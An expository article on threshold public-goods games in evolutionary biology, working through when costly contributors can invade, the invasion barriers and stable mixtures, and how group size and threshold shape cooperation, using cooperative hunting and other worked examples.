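# Threshold public-goods games in evolution: when costly altruists can invade and persist in groups

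## The game, and what it means for an altruist to invade

A threshold public-goods game is a model of joint effort in which a group obtains a benefit only if enough members contribute their own resources. Every member then shares the benefit, including those who contributed nothing. Social scientists worked out the basic versions in the 1980s. Biologists use the game to ask whether contributing can spread through a population in which almost nobody contributes and, if so, whether it takes over or settles at an intermediate share. This question belongs to evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973. In that theory, players inherit their strategies rather than choosing them, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves.

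Group hunting gives the standard picture. N animals live together, and their prey is so large that at least M of them must hunt to bring it down. Each hunter pays a cost c in energy and risk of injury. If M or more hunt, the group makes the kill and every member eats a share worth b, including the animals that stayed behind. If fewer than M hunt, the prey escapes and the hunters have paid c for nothing. An animal that hunts is a contributor and one that stays behind is a free rider. What each earns depends on how many of the other N−1 animals hunt:

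| Other members who contribute | Payoff to a contributor | Payoff to a free rider | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than M−1 | −c | 0 | −c |
| Exactly M−1 | b−c | 0 | b−c |
| M or more | b−c | b | −c |

The rest of the analysis depends on the middle row. When exactly M−1 others hunt, the remaining animal is pivotal, meaning its choice decides whether anybody eats. In every other row the outcome is already settled, and hunting only reduces the animal's payoff by c. In a group of five that needs three hunters, with b = 4 and c = 1, an animal with two hunting companions earns 3 by joining them and 0 by staying behind. If it has one hunting companion, or three, it earns 1 less by joining.

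### The linear game

Much of the literature on cooperation starts from a different payoff rule, the linear public-goods game, in which each contribution adds the same amount no matter how many others contribute. To keep the two games comparable, we again assume that each member receives a benefit b when everyone in the group contributes, so each contribution gives every member, including the contributor, b/N. In a group with j contributors, a free rider earns jb/N and a contributor earns jb/N − c.

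Switching from free riding to contributing therefore changes an individual's payoff by b/N − c, whatever the others do. If b is less than Nc, this change is a loss, so free riding always gives the higher payoff. But members of a group of contributors earn b − c each, while members of a group of free riders earn nothing. When b lies between c and Nc, individuals who each maximize their own payoff therefore all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed. This is the N-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the hunt (N = 5, b = 4, c = 1), an animal that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.8 from its own contribution.

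*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) describes an abrupt switch in the linear case as the benefit rises. The population goes from all free riders to all contributors when the multiplier on contributions, here b/c, passes the group size. The two types do not coexist on either side of that point.

How closely biology resembles the linear game is open to dispute. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, argued that theorists had given the linear game far too much attention. They listed enzymes secreted by microbes, cooperative hunting and nesting, and the fruiting bodies of social amoebas as goods whose benefit does not rise linearly, and they knew of no linear public good outside laboratory experiments on behaviour. That is limited evidence, since it depends on the literature they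 had read, but there are clear reasons to expect a nonlinear benefit in hunting. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, point out that large prey may require a large minimum number of hunters, that the chance of success may climb quickly as more join, and that it may level off once there are very many. The threshold game replaces this S-shaped curve with a single step. This is a crude simplification, but it keeps the feature that the linear game lacks, which is that the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute.

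### From one group to a population

The simplest evolutionary models assume a very large population in which a share x of individuals are contributors. Groups of N form at random, play once and dissolve, and individuals then reproduce according to their payoffs from the group's game. A free rider's offspring compete with everyone's, and not especially with those of its former group mates. David Sloan Wilson's "trait-group" model of group selection works the same way, and *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) treats it as equivalent to the standard evolutionary analysis of public-goods games.

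Random formation means that the number of contributors among an individual's N−1 companions follows a binomial distribution, as if each companion were a separate toss of a coin that lands "contributor" with probability x. Write d<sub>k</sub> for the gain from contributing when k companions contribute, which is the last column of the table. The average payoff of contributors minus that of free riders is then

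$$g(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{k}x^{k}(1-x)^{N-1-k}\,d_k .$$

This is the gain function, and the replicator dynamics turn it into a rate of change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,g(x).$$

Contributors increase when g(x) is positive and decline when it is negative. The factor x(1−x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 because the equation contains no mutation, so a type that has vanished cannot come back. Strategies may be inherited genetically or learned, since the equation requires only that those with higher payoffs become more common.

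A hunter in a group of five eats if at least two of its four companions hunt. When half the population hunts, this happens in 11 cases out of 16, so a hunter earns 4 × 11/16 − 1 = 1.75 on average. A free rider needs at least three hunting companions, which happens in 5 cases out of 16, so it earns 1.25 on average. The gain function is therefore +0.5, and hunters become more common. When a tenth of the population hunts, the gain function is about −0.8.

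Because of that change of sign, whether altruists can invade when rare is a separate question from whether they can resist invasion when common. A strategy invades when rare if its share increases from close to zero. A rare contributor is almost always grouped with N−1 free riders, so its success depends on d<sub>0</sub>, the gain from contributing alone. A strategy resists invasion when common if it recovers after a few individuals of the other type appear. For contributors, this depends on the other end of the column, the gain from contributing when all N−1 companions contribute. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show that these two end values settle both questions for any game of this type, whatever the values between them. (If an end value is exactly zero, the nearest non-zero entry decides.) In the five-animal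 hunt, a lone free rider among four hunters earns 4 while hunters in all-hunter groups earn 3, so free riders can invade a population of hunters.

Contributors and free riders can coexist stably at a share of contributors where g(x) is zero, provided that contributors do better than free riders just below that share and worse just above it, so that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. If each type can invade when rare, there must be a stable mixture somewhere between the two extremes. But a stable mixture can also exist when contributors can't invade. In the five-animal hunt, for example, a handful of contributors can't increase to the stable share because they do worse than free riders when contributors are rare.

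Biologists often describe the same thing in terms of evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. The strategy may involve chance, such as "hunt with probability 0.4". For two-strategy games like this one, the evolutionarily stable strategies correspond to the stable resting points of the replicator dynamics. Peña and colleagues note that the same gain function also gives the direction of selection on an individual's probability of contributing. A population in which 40 per cent of animals always hunt therefore has the same equilibrium condition as one in which every animal hunts 40 per cent of the time. Evolutionary stability doesn't determine which stable state a population will reach. Universal free riding and a mixture with many contributors can both be stable in the same game, and the outcome depends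 on where the population started.

### Two meanings of altruism

Whether a contributor in this game deserves the name of altruist depends on whom one compares it with.

One comparison is between an altruist and its own group mates. In Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, altruists are at a disadvantage against the selfish members of their group, but the group as a whole does better for having them. The threshold contributor meets the first condition because in every mixed group it earns exactly c less than the free riders. It earns b−c to their b if the hunt succeeds, and −c to their 0 if it fails. For the second condition, Schonmann and colleagues require group performance to rise with the number of altruists, but in a one-shot threshold game it rises only at the step from M−1 contributors to M. If a group needs three hunters, for example, a fourth incurs the cost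 c without bringing in more meat.

The other comparison is between what a contributor gets and what it would have gotten by acting differently. Suppose a free rider mutated into a contributor while the rest of its group stayed the same. If it would be worse off whatever the others were doing, contributing is what Wilson called strong altruism. He called altruism weak when the altruist does worse than its group mates but doesn't lose in absolute terms. Help that goes only to others is always strong altruism. When the helper shares in the benefit, *The role of the ecological scaffold* notes, the altruism can be weak or strong, depending on how the helper's own share compares with the cost of helping.

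The linear game with b below Nc is a clear case of strong altruism, because the gain from contributing is negative in every group. When groups form at random, the gain function is an average of the d<sub>k</sub>, so if every d<sub>k</sub> is negative, the gain function is negative at every x. Strong altruists in random groups therefore decline whether they are rare or common. They can spread only if altruists meet one another more often than they would by chance, for instance because group members are relatives.

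Models of early self-copying molecules show the same divide. In *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system*, molecules that support a shared metabolism count as weak altruists because they also benefit from it, and molecules that are better at copying others count as strong altruists. When the molecules diffused faster, the system built on metabolic helpers survived and the one built on copiers collapsed.

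Whether the threshold contributor is a strong altruist depends on whether b exceeds c. Each member of a group ends up with b−c if everyone contributes and 0 if no one does, so with equal shares, full contribution is better than none only if b is greater than c. A pivotal individual also gains exactly b−c by contributing. So whenever full contribution is better than none, contributing is in the contributor's own interest in one of the situations in the table. A one-shot threshold contributor with b greater than c is therefore not a strong altruist, even though it does worse than its group mates.

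This argument has a narrow gap. A group can gain from having exactly M contributors even when b is smaller than c, as long as the total benefit Nb exceeds the total cost Mc. With five members, three hunters needed, c = 1 and b = 0.8, the group gains 1 overall while each hunter loses 0.2. Those hunters would be strong altruists, and in random groups they would disappear, since free riding is then the better choice in every row of the table. Models of the threshold game usually set b above c, which excludes this case.

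In the five-animal hunt, when half the population hunts, free riders earn 1 more than hunters in every mixed group, yet hunters average 1.75 across the population and free riders 1.25. Hunters do better overall because a hunter's own participation raises its group's chance of eating from 5/16 to 11/16, which outweighs the cost. Biologists who work with kin selection, the theory that traces altruism to its effects on relatives, would therefore not call such a hunter altruistic. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, explains that they reserve the word for behaviour that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproductive success, whereas theorists of group selection apply it to anything that selection disfavours within groups. The two schools predict the same change in the population but disagree about what to call the behaviour. In the threshold game, even the label "weak"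 depends on how common hunters are, because a hunter that gains on average when half the population hunts would lose on average when a tenth does.

### Where the model came from

Writers on collective action described many-person dilemmas well before anyone formalised this one. Archetti and Scheuring cite Mancur Olson (1965) and Garrett Hardin (1968), and note that an N-person prisoner's dilemma appeared only in the 1970s, more than twenty years after the two-person game.

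The threshold version was developed in economics and political science. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed a good that a group obtains only if enough people make a fixed contribution, both with and without a refund when the attempt fails. Under either rule, they found an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number of people contribute. The table shows why in the case without refunds. With exactly M contributors, each is pivotal and would lose b−c by withdrawing, while anyone else who joined would lose c and gain nothing. But this equilibrium requires people to know which M of them should contribute, and random groups in an evolving population have no such arrangement. When half the population hunts, half of all five-animal groups contain too few hunters and nearly a fifth contain more than they need.

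A year later Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied the case M = 1, where a single volunteer is enough. A player does better to hold back if someone else will volunteer, but to volunteer if nobody else will. Diekmann connected this with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders. He also found that when everyone volunteers with the same equilibrium probability, the expected payoff is no better than what a player could guarantee by volunteering, which is b−c in the notation used here.

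In biology, Lee Dugatkin's 1990 model also needed only one contributor, but let contributors split the cost. In 1991, Uzi Motro solved the games in which each additional contributor always adds more than the last, or always adds less. A threshold strictly between 1 and N fits neither case, because the extra benefit is zero, then b, then zero again. *The evolution of n-player cooperation* (Bach, Helvik and Christiansen, 2006) studied such thresholds in group foraging, starting with three players. It found that contributors and free riders can coexist if the cost is low enough relative to the benefit, and that coexistence disappears abruptly once the cost passes a critical value. Even when they can coexist, an unstable equilibrium at a lower frequency of contributors prevents contributors from spreading when rare.

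The game has no standard name. Some authors use "volunteer's dilemma" only for M = 1 and call the game with a higher threshold a "teamwork dilemma", while Archetti and Scheuring use "volunteer's dilemma" for every value of M. Others call it a many-player snowdrift game, after a two-player story about drivers who must clear a blocked road, or a stag hunt when every member has to contribute. Results published under one name often don't hold under another, because changing the threshold changes which populations contributors can invade.

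## Random groups: when contributors spread and when they settle at a stable share

Contributing benefits an individual only when that individual is pivotal. Whether contributors spread in randomly formed groups therefore depends on how often individuals are pivotal, which depends on how common contributors already are.

### The chance of being pivotal

A contributor receives the benefit if at least M−1 of its N−1 companions also contribute. Its average payoff is b times the probability of that event, minus c. A free rider adds nothing to the count, so it receives the benefit only if at least M of its N−1 companions contribute, and its average payoff is b times the probability of that. The two events differ only when exactly M−1 companions contribute. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes everything else, and the gain function becomes

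$$g(x)=b\binom{N-1}{M-1}x^{M-1}(1-x)^{N-M}-c .$$

The expression that multiplies b is the probability that an individual is pivotal. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of picking M−1 contributors from N−1 companions, and the powers of x and 1−x give the chance that those companions contribute while the other N−M do not. Contributors increase when this probability is larger than c/b and decline when it is smaller. Doubling both b and c makes the population change faster but doesn't affect the final share of contributors.

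When M lies strictly between 1 and N, the pivot probability is zero at x = 0, where no companion contributes, and zero again at x = 1, where too many do. In between it climbs to a single peak. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give a short proof. The logarithm of the pivot probability is, up to a constant, (M−1) ln x + (N−M) ln(1−x). Both terms bend downwards, so their sum has only one maximum, and its slope (M−1)/x − (N−M)/(1−x) is zero at

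$$\hat{x}=\frac{M-1}{N-1}.$$

At that share an individual has M−1 contributing companions on average, which is exactly the number that makes it pivotal. The height of the peak is the highest cost-to-benefit ratio at which contributors can persist:

$$\gamma=\binom{N-1}{M-1}\left(\frac{M-1}{N-1}\right)^{M-1}\left(\frac{N-M}{N-1}\right)^{N-M}.$$

Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, attribute this condition to the 2006 analysis by Bach and colleagues. If c/b is above γ, free riders do better than contributors at every x, so contributors disappear whatever their starting share.

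In a group of five that needs three hunters, γ is 6/16, or 0.375. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1. All five animals would be better off if they all hunted, and a pivotal animal would gain by hunting. But an animal is pivotal with probability at most 0.375, so hunting raises its average benefit by at most 0.75. This is less than c, so hunters die out.

### One contributor, several, or everyone

If one contributor is enough (M = 1), the pivot probability is (1−x)<sup>N−1</sup>. It starts at 1 and falls steadily as contributors become common. A lone contributor among free riders is always pivotal and earns b−c. Its companions earn more, b each, but they are a tiny fraction of all free riders, and the rest sit in groups without a contributor and earn nothing. Rare contributors therefore invade. As they spread, they increasingly end up in groups that already have a contributor, and their advantage shrinks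 until it vanishes at

$$x^{*}=1-\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

With N = 5 and c/b = 0.2, this stable share is 0.331. At this share, about 13 per cent of groups contain no contributor and get nothing.

A threshold between 1 and N removes the advantage of the rare contributor, because one contributor among free riders can't reach the threshold alone. It loses c and receives nothing. However large the benefit b, contributors decline when their share x is low enough, because the probability of being pivotal shrinks in proportion to x<sup>M−1</sup>. In a group of five that needs three contributors, when 1 per cent of the population contributes, an individual is pivotal about six times in 10,000, so b would have to be roughly 1,700 times c for contributors to break even.

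If c/b is below γ, however, the pivot probability exceeds c/b at intermediate shares of contributors, crossing it once on the way up and once on the way down. The lower crossing is the invasion barrier, where contributors decline just below it and increase just above it. The upper crossing is a stable mixture because contributors increase just below it and decline just above it. For N = 5, M = 3 and c/b = 0.2, the crossings satisfy 6x²(1−x)² = 0.2. This gives x(1−x) = 0.183, so x is 0.240 or 0.760. A population that starts with 23 per cent contributors therefore loses them all, while one that starts with 25 per cent climbs to 76 per cent.

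The earlier hunt, with b = 4 and c = 1, has a slightly higher cost ratio, so its barrier is 0.286 and its stable share is 0.714. Hunters therefore lost ground when a tenth of the population hunted and gained when half did.

Free riders do little damage at the stable mixture. With c/b = 0.2, about 91 per cent of groups reach the threshold of three, and the average payoff is 0.75b, about 6 per cent below the 0.8b that everyone would get if all contributed. If nobody contributed, the payoff would be zero. Most of the gain from full contribution over universal free riding therefore comes from getting past the barrier to the stable mixture.

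Economists knew both crossings before biologists did. Nöldeke and Peña trace the condition to Palfrey and Rosenthal, whose players are willing to choose at random whether to contribute only if the pivot probability equals c/b. Both the barrier and the stable mixture are equilibria in that analysis, but under the replicator dynamics any small disturbance carries the population away from the barrier.

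If every member has to contribute (M = N), the pivot probability is x<sup>N−1</sup>, which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. It crosses c/b only once, so there is a barrier but no stable mixture. For N = 5 and c/b = 0.2, the barrier is the fourth root of 0.2, or 0.669. Contributors die out below that share and take over the population above it. A rare free rider in a population of contributors can't profit, because its refusal makes its group fail and it earns nothing, while contributors in other groups earn b−c. At the barrier, 67 per cent of individuals contribute, but only about 13 per cent of groups consist entirely of contributors and so succeed, which is enough for contributors to break even.

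| Threshold (N = 5, c/b = 0.2) | Pivot probability | Invasion barrier | Stable shares of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | (1−x)<sup>4</sup> | none | 0.331 |
| M = 3 | 6x²(1−x)² | 0.240 | 0 and 0.760 |
| M = 5 | x<sup>4</sup> | 0.669 | 0 and 1 |

The rows for M = 1 and M = 5 mirror each other because swapping contributors and free riders turns one pivot probability into the other, so 0.331 and 0.669 add up to 1.

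De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calls the game with a middle threshold a "hybrid game" when c/b is below γ, because it combines the stable mixture of the volunteer's dilemma with the barrier of the stag hunt. When c/b is above γ, he classes it as a prisoner's dilemma. He takes the distance from the barrier to 1 as the probability that cooperation evolves, assuming that every starting share is equally likely. For c/b = 0.2, this probability is 0.76 when three of five must contribute and 0.33 when all five must. The measure is reasonable for comparing games but a poor guide to whether a new mutation will spread. A mutation starts near zero, below the barrier in both games, so it has no chance of spreading in an infinite population with random groups.

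How often a rare contributor is pivotal also depends on what everyone else does. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, studied a game in which the group needs about half of the possible contributions. Among pure free riders, a single contributor is never pivotal, and the population remains all free riders. They then replaced the free riders with "hump-shaped" players, who match the contributions of others up to about half and cut back beyond that, a pattern that experimenters find in about 10 per cent of people. A group of these players never passes the threshold alone, but one unconditional contributor always pushes it over. Contributors then invade when rare and settle into a stable mixture with the hump-shaped players.

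At N = 12, the group size analysed in most detail, hump-shaped players could also invade the ordinary mixture of contributors and free riders. That mixture is therefore stable against shifts in the shares of its two types, but a third strategy can still upset it.

### Counting sign changes instead of solving equations

The one-shot threshold game is unusually easy to analyze because the benefit appears in only one term of the gain function. Under other payoff rules it appears in several, and the gain function can be a polynomial of degree N−1, which has no general formula for its roots once groups have more than five members. Most earlier studies therefore treated each payoff rule separately, using long algebra or a computer. Peña and colleagues showed that much of this work was unnecessary, because most of the results can be found from the signs of the gains from contributing.

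Their method starts by writing down the gains in order, d<sub>0</sub> to d<sub>N−1</sub>, and keeping only the signs. For a group of five in which b exceeds c, the three thresholds give:

- M = 1: + − − − −
- M = 3: − − + − −
- M = 5: − − − − +

The number of mixtures at which contributors and free riders do equally well equals the number of sign changes in the list, or falls short of it by an even number. A short calculation shows why. Write y for the ratio of contributors to free riders, x/(1−x), and divide the gain function by (1−x)<sup>N−1</sup>, which is positive for any mixture:

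$$\frac{g(x)}{(1-x)^{N-1}}=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{k}d_k\,y^{k}.$$

As x goes from 0 to 1, y runs through all the positive numbers. The right-hand side is an ordinary polynomial in y whose coefficients have the same signs as the gains. Descartes' rule of signs, a seventeenth-century result that limits the number of positive roots by the number of sign changes, then applies directly. (Roots that coincide count separately.)

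One sign change therefore means exactly one root. If the list begins with a plus, contributors gain when rare and lose when common, so the root is a stable mixture. If it begins with a minus, the root is a barrier. This covers M = 1 and M = N without any formula for the pivot probability. With a threshold in between, the list begins with a minus and changes sign twice, so there are either two roots or none. To tell which, we also need to know whether the gain function's maximum is above zero. For the threshold game, this means comparing c/b with γ.

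*Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) analyses a threshold game in which contributors split the cost. It proves that the game has a barrier and a stable mixture only when the cost ratio is below a critical value, but the proof is long and specific to that game. Peña and colleagues obtained the result more simply, from two observations. First, the signs run minus, plus, minus for any positive costs, provided a pivotal contributor gains. Second, raising the general level of costs lowers the gain function everywhere, so its maximum passes through zero only once. This argument doesn't depend on how contributors split the cost.

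The same reasoning applies if an S-shaped benefit curve replaces the threshold game's sharp step, so that each extra contributor first adds more than the last and later adds less, while the cost stays constant. The net gain from contributing then rises and later falls, so its sign can change at most twice. A barrier and a stable mixture can appear just as they do with a step. Bach and colleagues proved this for S-shaped curves that meet an extra condition on how they bend, and Peña and colleagues later showed that it holds for all S-shaped curves.

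Individuals can also vary in how much they contribute, as in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025), where the benefit is an S-shaped function of the group's total contribution. There is mostly a single stable level of contribution when the threshold is low, both a stable and a repelling level when it is intermediate, and only a repelling level when it is high.

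Counting signs doesn't locate the roots, so the values 0.240 and 0.760 still have to come from the equation. If the list has three or more sign changes, several arrangements of barriers and mixtures also remain possible, but most public-goods games in the literature have at most two changes. Peña and colleagues give one example in which earlier work had allowed for up to N−1 mixed equilibria, and counting signs shows that there are at most two for any group size.

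### How coexistence breaks down as the cost rises

A higher cost brings the barrier and the stable mixture closer together. In a group of five that needs three contributors, they move as follows:

| c/b | Invasion barrier | Stable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.848 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| 0.30 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 0.35 | 0.408 | 0.592 |
| 0.37 | 0.459 | 0.541 |
| Above 0.375 | none | none |

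At a ratio of 0.375 the two meet at one half, and above it both are gone. A population with 54 per cent contributors at a ratio of 0.37 has none, eventually, at 0.38. This is the abrupt loss of coexistence that Bach and colleagues found and called a "catastrophic event". The algebra is simplest in their groups of three. If two of the three must contribute, the gain function is 2bx(1−x) − c, and the equilibria are

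$$x=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-2c/b}}{2}.$$

The term under the square root reaches zero when c is half of b. Contributors make up about half the population when c is just below b/2 and go extinct when it is just above.

Contributors become vulnerable well before the cost reaches its critical value. A disaster would have to cut their share by 52 percentage points to push the population below the barrier at a ratio of 0.20, but by only a little over 8 points at 0.37. A population could therefore still have a majority of contributors and be close to losing them all.

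Lowering the cost again doesn't bring contributors back. Once they have disappeared, the population is at x = 0, which lies below the barrier at every positive cost. Even if b is a thousand times c, a group of five that needs three contributors has a barrier at about 1.3 per cent. Two populations with identical payoffs can therefore differ permanently because one of them went through a period of high costs, so the current cost and benefit aren't enough to predict whether a population has contributors.

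*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) describes the same dependence on history in a game where some contributors also maintain a protective mechanism, which works only if enough of them maintain it. This adds a running cost to their ordinary contribution. They recover that cost only in groups where their participation is needed to reach the required number and where free riders have created a risk to guard against. A few participants can't establish the mechanism, but it can be stable once it exists.

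When one contributor is enough, the stable share shrinks smoothly towards zero as c approaches b, and contributors come back if the cost falls again, because they can invade when rare. The sudden collapse also doesn't occur in two-person games. With N = 2 the threshold can only be 1 or 2, so the list of gains has two entries and at most one sign change, and a barrier and a stable mixture can't occur together. Bach and colleagues concluded that results from two-person games don't carry over safely to larger groups.

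### Why strong altruism fails in random groups

An older theorem shows that strong altruists can't coexist with free riders in randomly formed groups, let alone take over, because every entry in their list of gains is negative. It applies only to strong altruists, so it doesn't rule out all altruism in such groups. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, the preprint of their 2013 paper, credit the theorem to Matessi and Jayakar (1976) and to a later treatment by Kerr, Godfrey-Smith and Feldman (2004).

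William Hamilton reached the same conclusion in 1975 with a model in which group members also compete with one another to reproduce. *Solving the prisoner’s dilemma trap in Hamilton’s model* derives the change from one generation to the next. Each individual starts with a fitness of 1, an altruist gives up c, and its companions share the benefit equally among themselves, so that an individual whose companions all contribute receives b. If x is the share of altruists in one generation, the share in the next is

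$$x'=x\,\frac{1-c+bx}{1+(b-c)x}.$$

The numerator is the average fitness of altruists, and the denominator is the average fitness of the population. The fraction is below 1 whenever x is below 1. When altruists are very rare, x′ is close to (1−c)x, so with c = 0.1 they lose about a tenth of their share each generation, however large b is. Groups with more altruists send out more offspring, but under random grouping altruists have, on average, no more altruistic companions than free riders do. David Sloan Wilson initially suggested that differences between local environments might make groups uneven enough for strong altruism to succeed, but other researchers soon corrected this error.

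The theorem does not apply to threshold contributors when b exceeds c, because one entry in their list of gains is then positive. They receive that gain only when they are pivotal. If M is 2 or more, rare contributors almost never are, so their share at first falls at a rate of about c, just as a strong altruist's does. In random groups, threshold contribution can become profitable at higher shares if c/b is below γ, whereas strong altruism is unprofitable at every share.

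The theorem also rests on assumptions about how groups form and how individuals reproduce, such as that groups break up after a single generation. In *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, Fletcher and Zwick (2004) kept groups together for longer. The altruists' share of the population falls in the first generation, but groups that happened to start with many altruists grow more. By the second generation, altruists are therefore concentrated in these groups, even though the groups formed at random. Their gains in that generation can exceed their earlier losses, and Fletcher and Zwick found that altruism could rise to high levels even when it started out rare.

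Another assumption is that offspring copy a single parent. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* instead requires two different parents from the same group. In a group of two, an altruist and its free-riding partner must then mate with each other, and each offspring is equally likely to inherit either strategy. The altruist's lower payoff no longer puts it at a disadvantage to its partner, and the pair has more offspring than a pair of free riders. Rare altruists multiply by a factor of 1 + (b−c)/2 per generation, so they increase whenever b exceeds c. For larger groups, the paper finds that altruism becomes the only stable outcome when the cost is small and the shared benefit is large. The result depends on animals mating within the same temporary group in which they help one another.

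## How group size and the threshold change the outcome

Most of the examples so far have involved five animals, three of which must hunt, but real groups vary in size, and larger prey need more hunters. Changing the group size N or the threshold M changes how often an individual is pivotal, which affects the invasion barrier, the stable share of contributors, the chance that a group succeeds and the average payoff. These four quantities don't always move in the same direction, so the common claim that larger groups cooperate less can be true of one and false of another.

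### When one contributor is enough

Contributors in the volunteer's dilemma (M = 1) settle at x* = 1−(c/b)<sup>1/(N−1)</sup>, the share at which an individual's companions all free ride with probability c/b. A group fails only if all N of its members free ride, which happens with probability

$$(1-x^{*})^{N}=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}.$$

With c/b = 0.2, this gives:

| N | Stable share of contributors | Contributors per group | Groups that fail | Average payoff |
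|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 4% | 0.8b |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 13% | 0.8b |
| 20 | 0.08 | 1.62 | 18% | 0.8b |

In a larger group, each individual contributes less because it has more companions to rely on, and the group as a whole fails more often. At the stable share, the companions of any given member all free ride with probability 0.2, whatever the group size, and the group fails only if that member free rides as well. In a pair, the member contributes 80 per cent of the time, which cuts the failure rate from 20 per cent to 4. In a group of 20, it contributes only 8 per cent of the time, so it prevents few failures. As N grows, the failure rate approaches c/b from below.

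The average number of contributors per group stays close to 1.6 as group size changes. A pair can have at most two contributors, so with an average of 1.6 it rarely has none. In a group of 20, the number varies more widely around the same average, so it is zero more often.

Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, applied the model to alarm calls. An animal that sees a predator can warn the others at some risk to itself, and one call protects everyone. Archetti counts the damage when nobody calls instead of the benefit when somebody does, but *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) notes that these are two ways of describing the same game. With c/b = 0.3, the chance that nobody calls is 9 per cent with two observers, 26 per cent with ten and 29 per cent with fifty. (In experiments with people, according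 to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), individuals do contribute less in larger groups, but researchers typically don't find the predicted increase in failures.)

The average payoff is b−c, as Diekmann found, so it doesn't depend on group size. When c/b = 0.2, members lose an average of 0.2b both in pairs and in groups of 20. In pairs, they lose 0.16b to the cost of contributing and 0.04b to failures. In groups of 20, they lose 0.016b and 0.184b.

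A larger group could do much better than this if its members took turns. Each would bear the cost one time in N, the group would never fail, and the average payoff would be b − c/N, or 0.9b in a pair and 0.99b in a group of 20. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which keep watch in alternating bouts with little overlap. When individuals contribute independently, the losses from extra failures cancel everything a larger group could save by spreading the cost.

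### More members, same threshold

Bark beetles can overcome a tree's defences only if enough of them attack, and the number needed presumably depends more on the tree than on how many beetles are nearby. In cases like this, the group size N can grow while the threshold M stays the same. Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, proved that if b and c also stay the same, the invasion barrier and the stable share both fall.

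In the threshold game the reason is visible in the pivot probability. Write p<sub>N</sub>(x) for its value in a group of N. Adding one member multiplies it by

$$\frac{p_{N+1}(x)}{p_N(x)}=\frac{N(1-x)}{N-M+1}.$$

This factor is above 1 when x is less than (M−1)/N and below 1 when x is greater. If contributors are scarce, an extra companion may be the contributor the group was missing. If they are plentiful, an extra companion makes the group more likely to reach the threshold without the focal individual's help.

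The curves for N and N+1 cross at x = (M−1)/N, which is also where the larger group's curve peaks. If contributors can persist in the larger group, this crossing lies above c/b. Each curve then has its barrier to the left of the crossing and its stable share to the right. On the left the larger group's curve is higher, so it reaches c/b at a smaller x and the barrier is lower. On the right the larger group's curve is lower, so it falls back to c/b at a smaller x and the stable share is lower as well. For M = 3 and c/b = 0.2:

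| N | Invasion barrier | Stable share | Contributors per group | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 3.8 | 91% | 0.75b |
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.365 | 3.6 | 77% | 0.70b |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.174 | 3.5 | 70% | 0.67b |
| Very large | near 0 | near 0 | 3.3 | 64% | 0.64b |

Larger groups have a smaller share of contributors, but contributors can start spreading from a lower frequency. In a population that forms groups of five, they spread only once they exceed a barrier of 24 per cent, while in one that forms groups of 20 the barrier is below 6 per cent. The advantage of larger groups is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the average number of contributors per group at the barrier hardly falls, from 1.2 in groups of five to 1.1 in groups of 20. The barrier also stays above zero for any finite group size N, so a single mutant contributor in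 a very large population still fails.

Peña and Nöldeke's proof covers any two-strategy game in which payoffs depend on the number of contributors but not directly on N. It rests on an identity that links the gain functions of neighbouring group sizes:

$$g_N(x)=g_{N+1}(x)-\frac{x}{N}\,g_{N+1}'(x).$$

At the larger group's barrier, g<sub>N+1</sub> is zero and rising, so g<sub>N</sub> is negative. Contributors in the smaller group still lose at that share, so the smaller group's barrier lies higher. At the larger group's stable share, g<sub>N+1</sub> is zero and falling, so g<sub>N</sub> is positive and the smaller group's stable share lies higher too. The same argument works for S-shaped benefits. It also explains why the barrier and the stable share both fall as groups grow, which Dugatkin in 1990 and Souza and colleagues in 2009 had seen only in numerical calculations.

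Adding a member to the group can also eliminate contributors, because the highest cost ratio c/b at which they can persist, γ, falls as N rises. In one of Peña and Nöldeke's examples, four contributors are needed, b is 2.8 and c is 1, so c/b is 0.357. Contributors can persist in groups of five, where γ is 0.42, but not in groups of six, where γ is 0.35.

With M fixed, however, γ doesn't fall all the way to zero. In very large groups the number of contributing companions follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, and γ approaches

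$$\gamma_\infty=\frac{(M-1)^{M-1}e^{-(M-1)}}{(M-1)!}.$$

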